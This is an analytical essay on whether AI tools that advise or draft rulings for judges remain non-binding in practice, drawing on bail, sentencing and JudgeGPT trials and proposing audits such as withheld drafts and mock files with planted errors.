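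She then asks for two drafts of equal length. The customer's draft awards 4,000 euros. The garage's draft awards less because the customer kept driving, and it has a notice where the refund would have gone, saying that the tool found no record of a payment. She searches the invoices and finds none either. Neither draft mentions the email in which the garage admits fault, but she finds it when she opens the thread to check when the customer stopped driving. She enters 4,000, writes two sentences on why she believes the first mechanic, and lets the tool complete the order. When she signs, the software deletes her note and asks nothing about the draft she rejected.

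She was partly lucky to find the email, since nothing on the screen led her to it. Suppose the whole process takes 12 minutes, while reading and signing a single draft would take three. She can then decide 40 cases in an eight-hour day, over three times as many as if she wrote every order herself, but only half of the 80 on her list. If the court still expects 80, she will probably skip the note and ask for one draft.

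## What judges do when a machine advises them

Experiments are needed to show whether a hurried judge would skip the note and sign the draft. Most of the evidence from real courts concerns risk scores in criminal cases. The only randomised trial in a working court found that these scores changed few decisions, although critics had feared that judges would defer to them.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

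In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge sees people soon after their arrest and either releases them on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or demands cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal record to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new offence, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula turns these results into a recommendation, which is a signature bond if neither score exceeds 4 and there is no flag.

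Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge the assessment only in even-numbered cases. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial. The percentages in the last three rows are calculated from their counts.

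| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Recommended signature bonds that the judge refused | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Recommended cash bail that the judge refused | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| All cases in which the judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with 75.5 per cent of the tool's recommendations after seeing them, but this is weak evidence of deference because the judge also agreed with 69.9 per cent without having seen them. Seeing the tool's advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. (*Man and machine* reports that judges with the tool followed it 70 per cent of the time, which matches the figure for cases without it.) Even with the tool, the judge refused nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. The total amount of cash bail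 hardly changed, so the tool seems to have had more effect on who had to pay than on how many people did.

A judge can err by releasing someone who then misbehaves, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second error directly, but the two groups can be compared because the random split should give each about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If fewer of these people get a signature bond in one group, the judge must have demanded more needless cash bail in that group. In Imai and colleagues' earlier figures, 52.4 per cent of defendants got a signature bond and committed no new offence when the judge lacked the tool, against 53.1 per cent when the judge had it. Needless cash bail was thus about 0.7 percentage points rarer with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

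Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in either kind of mistake. The judge also got no better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

The judge was probably right not to follow the tool more often. On its own, the tool would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. So would Llama 3, an older language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts about each defendant. The researchers calculated that the court should show the judge the assessment only when both scores are fairly high and the tool has flagged violence. Even that would reduce mistakes about new offences by only about one percentage point.

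The trial has two weaknesses as evidence about judges in general. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe one judge deciding cases both with and without the tool, so the result may depend heavily on that judge's habits. The judge could also have learned from the even-numbered cases how the tool scores people and used that knowledge in the odd-numbered ones, which would make the tool's influence look smaller than it was.

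Recommendations may also influence judges more when a statute supports them. One did in Kentucky, where Albright found a much larger effect on borderline cases.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk tool that recommended keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. *Man and machine* summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. An offender's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while black offenders tended to get longer ones.

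The judges may have had good reasons for some of this leniency. A steady job, for example, might make prison more harmful and less necessary. The result for race is harder to defend, and *Man and machine* suggests that bias may explain it. Judges who are free to depart from the machine's advice can do so for bad reasons as well as good ones, and in Virginia they seem to have done both.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This was roughly the trade-off the legislature wanted. They assumed that people in prison would, if released, have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned the more dangerous people, the simulation may underestimate reoffending.

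The tool's influence on sentences declined over time. Theories of automation bias would predict growing influence, as judges got used to the software and checked it less. Perhaps the judges decided that the score added little to what they already knew, or perhaps the attention that comes with any new policy wore off.

Interviews also suggest that some judges rely on their own judgment. Yacoby and colleagues, for example, watched eight judges set aside the tool's explanations. But judges do not always describe their own reasoning accurately. *Man and machine* cites a 1975 study of bail by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges claimed to weigh factors including criminal history, employment and local ties, but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of three quarters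 of the participants.

These studies suggest another reason why risk scores have so little effect. A judge who already relies on the prosecutor's recommendation as a shortcut has little use for a second one. The studies also imply that a judge can sincerely report ignoring a draft that did influence her.

### Why the reassuring conclusion may not cover drafts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They think this should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. Laboratory work is consistent with their view. In one experiment with members of the public, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

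Some of the older field evidence is less clear. Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. In a court that had locked up 30 per cent of defendants, that ratio would bring the share down to about 21 per cent, which is a larger drop than Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest when they call the reduction small. The better reason to discount the figure is that over half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

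A small effect also has a drawback, because judges who ignored a good tool would lose much of its benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions by a machine-learning model and found that it could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. The judges in their data released defendants with a 75 per cent risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk.

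The main difficulty with applying the review's conclusion to generative AI is that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately left out research on generating documents. Almost all of their evidence comes from the United States and concerns scores, which a judge can disregard without writing anything extra. Familiarity with drafts might have the opposite effect from the one in Virginia, since a judge who has stopped writing her own orders may find it hard to start again.

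Risk tools are also fairly weak predictors. Given one defendant who will misbehave before trial and one who won't, the pretrial tools in one review ranked the two correctly 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Judges have good reason to distrust such tools, but much less reason to distrust a language model that applies a clear rule correctly every time, as GPT-5 did in Posner and Saran's follow-up experiment. It would be sensible for judges to follow such a model more often, but they would then get less practice at catching its errors.

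A draft's influence is also harder to measure than a recommendation's. A bail judge either follows the recommendation or doesn't, but the judge in the repair claim might raise the award from 2,500 to 2,800 euros while keeping the draft's chronology, its account of the mechanics' letters and its deduction for driving on. A researcher who compared only the final figures would record that the judge departed from the draft, even though the software had supplied nearly everything in the judgment.

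Judges have long experience with drafts by clerks and lawyers, and may read a machine's draft just as sceptically. Researchers can only find out by studying judges who use a language model in their own work, and the largest such study took place in Pakistan.

### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Its trial courts hold about 82 per cent of the country's 2.26 million pending cases. Mehmood and colleagues worked with the Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It uses retrieval-augmented generation to draw on about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and its footnotes link each answer to its sources.

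The trial randomly divided 1,559 judges from 118 district courts into three groups. The first group got the chatbot and a course on using it in judicial work, with six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom. These judges practised research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check for invented citations. The second group got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology instead. The third got only the general course. The first group was by far the largest because the academy wanted more judges to have the specific training.

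| Group | Judges | Logins per judge after 40 weeks | Prompts per judge after 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and specific training | 1,197 | Nearly 60 | Over 200 |
| Chatbot and general course | 180 | About 20 | Under 50 |
| General course only | 182 | No access | No access |

Training evidently mattered more than access. But the specific course included five homework assignments that required AI, and according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, the chat records cover lectures and homework. The figures may therefore overstate how much the judges used the chatbot in real cases.

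Some judges in the third group also used AI. Only about a quarter of judges were familiar with language models at the start, but by the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of those without JudgeGPT reported using generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore partly compares JudgeGPT with chatbots that the other judges found on their own.

Pakistan publishes case figures by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues tested whether districts where more judges took the specific course in March 2024 resolved more cases that year, relative to 2021 to 2023. In a district with median exposure, where about 20 per cent of judges had taken the course, they estimated a gain of 1,848 resolved cases a year, or 6.3 per cent of the average district's total. The judges did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

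The estimate is encouraging but calls for caution. If the whole gain came from the trained fifth of the judges, each of them would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases, with a tool they opened about one and a half times a week. The comparison between districts is also weaker than the one between judges, because the random draw decided which volunteers trained first, but a district's exposure also depended on how many of its judges had volunteered. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences beforehand between districts with more and less exposure, which partly eases this concern.

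Mehmood and colleagues had only one year of figures after the training began. Their July 2026 draft also lists a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be only a labelling error, but somebody should check the variable before a government plans its budget around the result. The researchers estimate savings of about 38 dollars for every dollar spent, so governments will be strongly tempted to rely on the result.

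Appeals fell slightly, by less than 1 per cent at median exposure, from an average of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. The fall is too uncertain to count as an improvement, but there was no sign that faster decisions led to more appeals. The figures cover appeals within the district courts, and nobody will know for years how often higher courts reverse the judgments. Appeal rates also exclude errors that the parties never learn about, such as an omission in a summary.

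Mehmood and colleagues also assessed the quality of the judgments by having a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course, without telling it which was which. It chose the later opinion in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and specific training, and in 42 per cent for the group without it. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other, roughly seven times in ten. But the difference between the groups was statistically uncertain, and a GPT model may favour text that another GPT model helped to write. The comparison also rewarded clear and well-reasoned opinions, which can still get the facts of the case wrong.

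### What the judges asked it to do

The chat records are the study's most useful evidence on whether the tool remained only an aid. Mehmood and colleagues sorted conversations by the role the judge gave the chatbot. The shares here are averages across 805 judges and add up to about 95 per cent in the published figures.

| What the judge wanted | Average share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the law | 54.8% | Precedents for dismissing an application for an injunction |
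| A decision, reasoning or a draft, with little guidance | 18.1% | Whether a man accused of smuggling should get bail |
| Help in carrying out a decision already made | 17.2% | A simpler version of a judgment for the parties |
| Feedback on the judge's own work | 3.8% | Comments on a draft |
| Unclear | 1.5% | |

In nearly a fifth of conversations, judges thus handed the evaluation or the reasoning to the AI. In one, a judge described two brothers fighting over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Under paragraph 55 of the CEPEJ guidelines, which do not apply in Pakistan, courts should not delegate this kind of work.

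Most judges rarely ask the AI outright for the right ruling in a particular case. When Mehmood and colleagues sorted the same conversations by task, such requests made up 7.8 per cent on average but only 0.9 per cent for the median judge, so a minority of judges accounts for much of the average.

The specific training led judges to use the chatbot more for improving their own text and summarising documents, and less for open-ended legal questions, which the course had warned often produced invented answers. They also seem to have more often made the decision themselves and then told the chatbot to carry it out. Mehmood and colleagues regard this as a shift to safer uses. They are probably right about improving text, but a summary can still leave out a decisive email.

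The study reports no clear fall in the share of conversations that delegated the decision or the reasoning. Even if the share did fall, the number of such conversations may have risen, because trained judges used the chatbot much more. If a fifth of a judge's prompts delegate something, going from 50 prompts to 200 raises the number that do from 10 to 40. A court that trains its judges well should expect more delegation in total unless the training greatly reduces the share.

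A judge who asks a chatbot who should win may not follow its answer. She might be testing a view she already holds, as she might with a colleague. The records show the prompts and the chatbot's answers, but the published analysis does not examine whether the answers influenced the judgments.

### How often judges reject a wrong answer

The trial therefore does not measure how often judges rejected a wrong suggestion, which is what matters most for a non-binding tool. Measuring that would require knowing how many of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The article *pakistani judges give their verdict on judgegpt* (2026) notes that the researchers report no hallucination rate. In it, Ash, one of the three researchers, argues that curing hallucinations requires connecting the model to a search tool that can verify sources, not just building a more intelligent model. JudgeGPT had such a tool, but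 its error rate remains unknown.

If 5 per cent of the answers were wrong, a judge who sent 200 prompts would have received ten wrong answers. The case totals could look the same whether she caught all ten or none. The outcomes listed in the AEA RCT Registry include use of the tool, samples of judgments and the judges' opinions of AI, but not whether judges rejected errors. Since the researchers hold the full text of the conversations, they could still check a sample of answers and look for the mistakes in later judgments.

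Experiments that come closer to measuring this have mostly tested people other than judges. Worledge et al. and Nielsen et al. both worked with law students, but neither gave them draft judgments. Tao et al. did plant bad suggestions, but their students were planning a data analysis rather than deciding a case.

Sitting judges are much rarer in this research. Posner and Saran compared GPT-4o with federal judges who had decided the case without an AI draft. Mehmood and colleagues studied far more judges than anyone else, but let them choose their own questions and did not plant errors. The Wisconsin judge received real recommendations, some of them bad, but they consisted of scores and a choice between two kinds of bond.

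Some judges have tested AI themselves. Rodriguez (2026), the Texas federal judge who sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided it, tried generative AI on a challenge to the state's 2021 election law, a case with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He used it to find documents and summarise testimony, and tested whether it could write a rough draft of the opinion. A judge who has presided over such a trial is unusually well placed to notice when a draft gets a witness wrong. The judge with 80 repair claims on her list would have to find the same kind of mistake from the papers in three minutes, without having heard either mechanic speak.

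## How to check that a tool is non-binding in practice

A court can learn whether its judges would catch such a mistake only by testing them. But some tools fail a much simpler check, because the court's documents or the software's screens show that judges are under pressure to follow the drafts. A circular might, for example, tell judges to follow them "unless there is good cause". An inspector should therefore begin by reviewing the documents and screens, which takes a few days and disturbs no cases.

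### Documents, screens and clicks

| What to inspect | Sign that judges are free | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Court rules, circulars and training slides | A plain statement that judges may ignore the tool | A request to follow it, even "for the trial period" |
| Appraisal and promotion criteria | No figures on use of the tool or agreement with it | Daily targets that only a judge who signs drafts can meet |
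| Default settings | No draft until the judge asks, and an empty outcome field | A draft and an outcome already on the screen |
| Steps after a rejection | The same as after an acceptance | An extra box, a pop-up or a second signature |
| Access to departures | Closed to everyone who manages the judge | A list by name for the court president |
| The supplier's contract | Limits on logging and a date for deletion | A right to keep judges' clicks "to improve the product" |

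The inspector should log in first as a judge and then as the court president, because a judge may not know what appears on the president's screen. The inspector should also talk to judges privately, because a request to follow the tool, like the one a judge described to Yacoby and colleagues, would not appear on any screen.

Official approval does not replace this inspection. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the AI rules of the New York courts, where a technology division approves tools for judges and staff. The division's approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task.

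The inspector can also time how long it takes to accept the tool's draft and how long it takes to change it. She decides a mock version of the repair claim in advance, so that thinking time doesn't count, and enters the decision both ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting 2,500 euros takes ten seconds and changing it to 4,000 takes 100. Of the 90 extra seconds, 30 go on changing the figure and checking the new text, which any disagreement requires, and 60 go on a compulsory box for reasons. A judge who rejects ten drafts a day spends ten minutes on the box, enough time to read and sign three more drafts.

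A tool can pass all these checks and still steer judges, because a figure can anchor even a judge who is free to reject it. The court has to measure decisions to detect this effect.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

The agreement rate is the easiest number to obtain, since the software usually stores both the draft and the judgment. A rate of 91 per cent could mean that the drafts are good, that judges are signing them unread, or that judges are asking for drafts only in easy cases. To tell these apart, the court needs to know how often its judges would have reached the same result without seeing the draft.

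A court can measure the tool's influence by withholding some drafts. In another invented example, the software writes a draft for each of 1,000 repair claims, but judges see only a random half of the drafts. If judges match the draft in 91 per cent of cases when they see it and in 82 per cent when they don't, the tool's influence is about nine percentage points. Judges who saw no draft departed from it in 18 per cent of cases, so showing it removed about half of all departures, assuming that it rarely pushed a judge away from the draft. By the same calculation, the recommendations in the Wisconsin trial removed just under a fifth of departures.

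The result needs a margin of error. With 500 cases in each group, the true influence probably lies between about 5 and 13 points. With 50 in each, the margin is 13 points either way, so the court could not rule out that the tool had no influence. The real margins are wider because decisions by the same judge tend to be similar.

The court must also decide in advance what counts as a match. A judge can change the figure and keep the reasoning, so it is better to compare the findings one by one: which mechanic the judge believed, whether she deducted a refund, and whether she reduced the award because the customer kept driving.

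Withheld drafts create a legal difficulty because CEPEJ wants the parties to have equal access to AI outputs, which could include these drafts. The court could avoid this by generating the drafts only after the judgment is final, using the software version and case file as they stood when the judge decided.

Even a precise measure of influence doesn't show whether the influence was good. To find out, the court could have experienced judges read each file without seeing the draft or the judgment, then use their conclusions to sort the drafts into sound and clearly wrong. In this invented example, 450 of the 500 drafts in each group are sound and 50 are clearly wrong.

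| | Judges match a sound draft | Judges match a wrong draft | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts withheld | 400 of 450 (89%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 82% |
| Drafts shown in court A | 445 of 450 (99%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 91% |
| Drafts shown in court B | 420 of 450 (93%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 91% |

The tool has the same nine points of influence in both courts. In court A, it helps judges reach sound results they would otherwise have missed, without repeating more errors than before. In court B, judges adopt 25 wrong drafts they would have avoided on their own. Williams recommends measuring both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, and considers the second more important.

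### How far a figure moves the judge

When the draft proposes an amount, the court can measure how far it pulls the judge. She writes down a first figure, sees the draft and then decides. The weight of advice is the distance she moves divided by the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final figure − initial figure) ÷ (advised figure − initial figure)

Suppose a judge would award an injured cyclist 10,000 euros, the draft proposes 16,000, and she ends at 13,000. She has moved 3,000 of a possible 6,000, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the draft, and 1 means that she adopted it. The judge who would have awarded 3,500 euros in the repair claim but settled on 2,800 after reading a draft for 2,500 has a weight of 0.7. (All these amounts are invented.)

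The formula is undefined when the judge's first figure equals the advice, and its results are erratic when the two are close. A high weight may be justified if the draft reminded the judge of an invoice she had overlooked. Writing down a first figure also partly protects her against anchoring, so the test probably understates the draft's influence on a judge who starts from it.

A second design does not need the first figure. The court gives two groups of judges the same mock file with drafts that differ only in the amount, say 2,000 euros for one group and 3,000 for the other. If the groups award 2,900 and 3,300 on average, the evidence cannot explain the gap, because it was the same for both. The difference of 1,000 euros in the drafts has produced a difference of 400 in the awards, a pull of 0.4.

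### Wrong drafts in mock files

The most useful number for a court is the correction rate, the share of wrong drafts that judges correct. A court can measure it by planting errors in mock files rather than in real cases, where a party might lose money or go to prison because of one.

In a hypothetical test, 20 judges each decide ten mock files with AI drafts, under their usual time pressure. Seven of the drafts are sound and three contain an error, but the judges don't know how many are wrong. Another 20 judges decide the same files without drafts, because judges also make some mistakes on their own.

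| Error in the draft | Judges with the draft who avoid it | Judges without a draft who avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts a refund that the garage never paid | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Applies a rule that no longer exists | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Omits the email in which the garage admits fault | 7 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The overall correction rate is 39 out of 60, or 65 per cent, but this average hides the worst result, which is that judges with the draft usually miss the email, while most judges without the draft find it. Williams points out that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, and argues that statistical methods don't apply here because a generated document is not a sample from a known set. Mock files partly answer this objection, since the court knows what each file contains and can count what the draft leaves out. But the result holds only for the version of the tool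 and the kind of case tested.

The court should also count how often judges reject the sound drafts. A judge who suspects a test may change every draft, which would give her a perfect correction rate but make the tool useless to her.

Judges who know they are in a test will probably read more carefully than usual, so the correction rate is best treated as an upper limit. Accidental errors in a tool can provide evidence from real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool scored each report from 1 to 20 and labelled some "mandatory" to investigate, a label staff could override only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault fed the tool wrong data, so it labelled some reports mandatory by mistake and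 scored others too low.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of all reports marked as mandatory but only 57 per cent of those marked mandatory by mistake. They also noticed scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. So they caught some errors without being warned, even where overriding the tool took extra effort.

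Some of the families in the 57 per cent may have needed a visit whatever their correct score was, so the figure does not measure the share of errors that staff missed. The hotline investigated about 45 per cent of all reports. The mock files need a group of judges without drafts for the same reason.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. They think people hired later might not do as well. A court should therefore repeat its test every year or two and report results separately for judges who have never worked without drafts.

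### Why a small pilot can mislead

Courts usually try a new tool on some of their cases first, as in the Wisconsin trial. This design assumes that advice in one case does not affect how the judge treats advice in another. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that this assumption is doubtful, because people like to be consistent. A judge who has drafts for only half of her files may largely ignore them to treat all the parties alike, then start to rely on them once every file has one.

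Raji and Liu express this as a formula in which the chance that a judge follows advice she disagrees with rises with the share of her cases that carry advice. Suppose the chance is 30 per cent plus 0.4 times that share, and that she disagrees with one draft in five. (The numbers are invented.)

| Share of files with a draft | Chance that she gives way when she disagrees | Decisions changed, among files with a draft |
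|---|---|---|
| Half | 30% + 20% = 50% | 10% |
| All | 30% + 40% = 70% | 14% |

A draft would change one decision in ten in the pilot but about one in seven in full use, even though the software and the judge's opinions stayed the same.

A pilot can also exaggerate a tool's effect. If the tool marks files that need a closer look, a judge may have time to respond to five marks a week during the pilot but not to ten a week afterwards, so she will respond to a smaller share of them. But people tend to trust a tool less after they see it fail, so a pilot with an unreliable early version may understate how readily judges will follow a better version, including when that version is wrong.

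To see how large the problem could be, Raji and Liu used the Wisconsin data to simulate the decisions of several judges who behave as the formulas predict. Dividing the cases with advice differently among these judges changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Imai and colleagues had tested whether advice in one case affected others and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that this test could not have detected an effect of the share of cases with advice, because it reshuffles the order of the cases but keeps that share the same.

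Their argument identifies a possible problem, based on simulated judges who follow formulas. Nobody has yet observed real judges changing in this way as a tool spreads, but a court can guard against the problem by randomising judges as well as cases. With 30 judges, it might give ten no drafts, ten a draft in half of their files and ten a draft in every file. If the last group defers to the drafts at a higher rate than the middle one, the share of files with drafts affects how readily judges defer.

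Randomly assigning judges to groups requires many more judges than a simple pilot, because some judges are more independent than others and chance could put the independent ones in the same group. Small courts would have to pool their trials, or have each judge spend a few months in each group and accept that habits may carry over from one to the next. A trial of this length also can't show how a judge is affected by going five years without writing an order of her own.

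### What the official instruments test

CEPEJ names two instruments that courts can use to check whether a generative AI system complies with its guidelines. The first is the *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), a questionnaire that CEPEJ adopted in December 2023 and later revised. Its 29 questions are for managers who buy or build court software, who are meant to answer them before acquiring a tool or when updating one. They can also have a supplier fill in the questionnaire as part of a bid. Some answers lead to the advice to "reconsider deploying this AI system".

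The questionnaire covers 14 risks. Risk 12, which the guidelines cite in support of paragraph 60, is the "disempowerment" of judges and the weakening of their accountability by AI that nobody can explain. CEPEJ places this risk under the principle of transparency, where the questions concern whether experts can audit the source code and training data, whether the model's criteria and weightings are understandable, and whether the records for audits are in plain language.

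Those questions test whether people can inspect the software, not whether judges follow it. A simple published formula would pass easily, yet judges could still follow it in every case. A judge might well resist an opaque model because she doesn't understand it. An honest manager would have to answer that the billions of weightings in a large language model are not understandable, but that answer only leads to a reminder to explain the model better.

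CEPEJ also asks more relevant questions, such as whether users have a human alternative to the tool and can easily opt out, which bears on risk 14, the forced use of AI. It also asks whether the tool makes it easier to profile judges, and suggests removing their names from the data. But it describes that risk mainly as litigants looking for a favourable judge, not superiors counting how often judges depart from the tool. The questionnaire mentions A/B testing, which usually means comparing two versions of something, but uses the term for changing a prompt slightly to see whether the output changes, a test that involves no judges. None of the 29 questions is about how often judges depart from the tool or catch its mistakes.

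*Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems* (Quiniou, 2025) describes how four countries tried the questionnaire in 2024. Spain and Estonia assessed speech transcription tools, France assessed a tool that removes names from published judgments, and Italy assessed one that allocates criminal cases. Some countries reported real faults in their answers. The Estonian tool had trouble with certain dialects, and the French tool was worse at disguising foreign place names than French ones until staff changed the model.

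This exercise comes close to a published audit of court tools, but the institutions assessed their own systems, and Quiniou had helped to design the questionnaire. None of the four tools suggests a decision, so the exercise could not test influence on judges. Quiniou recommends trying it on higher-risk tools, such as those for decision support. The Wisconsin trial, which outside researchers analysed and published, is a better model for auditing influence.

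The second instrument is HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how any AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four steps: analysing the context, consulting the people affected, assessing the risks, and planning how to reduce them. The organisation rates each harm by how serious it is, how many people it affects, how reversible it is and how probable it is, and repeats the exercise as the system changes.

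HUDERIA's lists of risk factors describe the judge's situation better than risk 12 does. They cover whether people can override the system, whether those who oversee it have the training and authority to do so, and whether surveillance or stress could erode its operators' professional autonomy. They also include an "illusory" sense of oversight, in which a person nominally supervises a task that the system largely carries out. This fairly describes a judge with 80 drafts to sign. The lists do not provide a way to measure how illusory the oversight is, so a court would need its own evidence, such as a correction rate. It could also use this evidence in the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act will require for high-risk tools.

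The 2025 guidelines go further than either instrument because they involve tests in working courts. In the first phase, courts evaluate workload, user satisfaction, and the time staff need to adapt. In the second, CEPEJ wants A/B tests to compare efficiency, checks for bias in decisions, and an analysis of how people use the tool. The third phase requires a positive evaluation of the earlier ones, separate approval for each step, and a plan for returning to the old system.

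Most of these measures would favour a tool whose drafts judges sign without checking. It would be fast, its decisions would be consistent, and it might be popular. An independent technical audit might not expose the problem either, since an auditor can examine the code without watching how judges use it. The A/B tests also come too early, in the second phase, whereas software that proposes draft decisions arrives only at the end of the third. A court should repeat the tests at that point and withhold some of the drafts, which would measure the drafts' influence on judges as well as speed, at little extra cost.

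The plan for going back also needs a trigger set in advance. For example, a court might decide to withdraw the drafts if judges catch fewer than 80 per cent of planted factual errors. Without such a figure, a court that has already cut its staff will find reasons to keep using them. In its June 2026 report, CEPEJ noted reports that AI makes legal work faster, but it had no evidence so far that justice had become fairer or decisions more accurate.

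### Records that check the tool can also press the judge

Measuring a tool's influence in real cases requires a record of what it proposed and what the judge decided. That record also shows each time she departed from the tool's proposal. If she believes that her court president may read it, she has a reason to sign the next draft, and the audit creates the pressure it was supposed to detect. Without a record, though, a court can't tell whether its judges are deciding for themselves or signing drafts without reading them.

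The guidelines address both sides of this dilemma. CEPEJ calls for full traceability and refers to a technical standard under which organisations log errors and "user interactions", but it also wants courts to remove anything that presses judges to justify a departure. As a partial answer, it says judicial data should stay under the exclusive control of the judiciary. This excludes the ministry and the supplier, but not court presidents or, in some countries, the bodies that promote and discipline judges, because they belong to the judiciary.

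| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing only totals for a group | Readers singling out one judge | Small courts, and extremes that cancel out |
| Custody by a separate judicial research unit | Access by managers, ministries and suppliers | Leaks, and later changes to the rules |
| A ban on using the data in appraisals | Open rewards and penalties | What a president who has seen the data remembers |
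| Sampling only judges who consent | Recording judges against their will | Volunteers who are more careful than the rest |

Court-wide totals protect the anonymity of judges in a court of 50, but in a court of three, everyone can guess whose departures lowered the figure. Totals can also hide a judge who never departs from the drafts. If one judge signs all 100 of her drafts and another signs 60 of 100, the average of 80 per cent looks acceptable. The research unit should therefore examine the spread between judges and publish it without names, and only for groups large enough that no judge can be identified.

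A ban on using the data in appraisals is the easiest remedy to adopt but the hardest to enforce, because a court president who knows that a judge rejects half of the tool's drafts may let that influence a promotion decision without saying so. The ban works only if he cannot obtain the data, so someone else must hold it. It also protects a judge who signs every draft unread. The court can still act on parties' complaints and on errors in her judgments, as it did before the logs existed. Some careless judges will escape notice, but that seems better than making every careful judge worry that someone is counting her rejections.

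When a check depends on judges' consent, those who volunteer may be unusually careful or unusually fond of the software, so their results may not hold for their colleagues. A request from a court president is also hard to refuse, so the research unit should ask the judges itself and tell no one which judges declined.

Mock case files should be the regular check, because they show whether judges catch the tool's errors without recording departures from its output in real cases. An occasional study of real cases is still necessary, because only real cases put judges under the ordinary pressure of a full caseload. Each study should last a few months, with names removed and the data held in separate custody, and the records should be deleted at the end.

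Deleting the log of clicks is not enough, because anyone who holds both the rejected draft and the judgment can compare them and see that the judge departed from the draft. But the court has a good reason to keep old drafts. If the software turns out to have invented refunds in other repair claims, somebody will need the drafts to find the customers who lost money. The research unit could keep them under seal until the time for appeals has passed, and search them earlier only if someone reports a fault in the software.
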